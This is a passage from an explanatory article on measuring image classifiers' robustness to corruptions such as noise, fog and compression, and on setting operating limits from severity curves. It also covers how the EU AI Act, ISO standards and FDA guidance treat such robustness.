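The size of the shortfall is more informative. The best ImageNet network lost 0.11 points under noise, while RLAT, a CIFAR-10 network, lost 8 points under contrast changes. RLAT also ranked first of seven on the usual benchmark's JPEG images but fifth over the human range, which includes heavier compression. Testing over the human range can therefore reveal weaknesses that testing at a fixed set of levels misses.

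The requirement has serious gaps as a basis for an operating limit. Human performance is not a useful standard in conditions where people fail too. If neither a driver nor the classifier can detect a pedestrian in dense fog, the classifier has not violated the requirement, but the car is still dangerous.

The requirement also does not account for the consequences of errors. A loss of 0.11 points counts as a failure even on the recycling line, where 90% accuracy is enough. For a system that looks for lithium batteries, matching a person who has a fifth of a second to look may be far too low a standard. The requirement also averages over the whole tolerated range, so a steep drop at the upper end of that range may lower the average only slightly.

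The human range is more useful for deciding what to fix. If accuracy falls below the threshold while people can still recognise the object, better training may help. If people can't recognise it either, the operator probably needs a better lamp or camera.

### From synthetic corruption to real conditions

Everything so far assumes that artificial noise or fog lowers accuracy as much as real noise or fog does. The evidence is mixed. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that training methods which helped with ImageNet-C's artificial blur also helped with 1,000 real blurry photographs. But in 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little, or not at all, to natural ones, such as new photographs from other sources.

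The two results are compatible. Artificial and real blur remove the same fine detail, so a network that classifies images accurately under one should do so under the other. New photographs differ from the old ones in viewpoint, background and choice of objects, which training on noise or blur does not address. Synthetic tests should therefore be most trustworthy for corruptions with simple physics, such as sensor noise and defocus, and for JPEG compression, where the test may use exactly the same software as the camera.

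An operating limit is harder to set for weather. The classifier that Dünkel and colleagues tested did better on generated weather than on real weather photographs, so a limit based on curves for generated weather would probably be too high. Fog lowered its accuracy the most, perhaps because fog can hide the object completely.

A classifier can also misclassify generated pictures that show no weather effects. ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of ordinary pictures from the image generator, and 74% after the researchers adapted the generator to ImageNet's style. Changing the generator alone therefore raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, enough to considerably shift the severity at which accuracy falls below a threshold.

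The operator can check the synthetic curve against a few real measurements. On the recycling line, the operator could dim the lamps, photograph 100 items at a meter reading of 0.10 and label them by hand. If the synthetic test predicted 95% accuracy and the classifier gets only 88 right, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the operator should lower the limit until someone finds the cause. For fog, the classifier can run for a season without anyone acting on its answers, while people label the images and a visibility meter records the conditions.

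Tests on real images can't entirely replace synthetic ones, because the most dangerous conditions may occur on only a few days a year and testers can't choose their severity, such as by photographing dense fog at 20 set strengths. A sensible approach is to use synthetic images to find the shape of the curve and real ones to check its position.

### What rules and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans can help achieve this. The article doesn't prescribe how to measure robustness, set a minimum accuracy or mention severity curves. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

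The instructions for use come closer to an operating limit. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires them to include the accuracy and robustness for which the developer has tested the system, any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them, and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. A developer who knows that accuracy drops steeply in fog would have to mention fog, but apparently would not have to publish a curve.

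In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) use machine-learning research to examine the difficulties of applying these rules, and offer their analysis as a basis for the missing standards and measurement methods. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, includes documented limits and reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. This is one institute's interpretation and goes beyond the wording of the law.

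These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed on 8 July 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The law cites the delayed preparation of standards as one reason compliance has been harder than expected.

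For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as when glare blinds an intact camera. It requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers risks from incorrect or inadequate outputs of AI components.

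The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists sections on defining the range of inputs and on "metrics, measurements and threshold design", both needed to set an operating limit. But the published scope describes properties that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and doesn't mention a severity curve. ISO proposed a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, for general requirements, but its status code shows that ISO abandoned the proposal in March 2026.

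The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* is draft guidance with nonbinding recommendations, so it can't require manufacturers to measure a robustness curve. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda, below the agency's priority topics.

None of these published texts explicitly requires a severity curve, but a curve is good evidence for what several of them require. For the recycling line, the instructions could state that the classifier was at least 90% accurate at noise levels up to 0.125, with 95% confidence on 500 images. They could also state that automatic sorting stops at a meter reading of 0.108 and that nobody has tested the classifier with a dirty lens.
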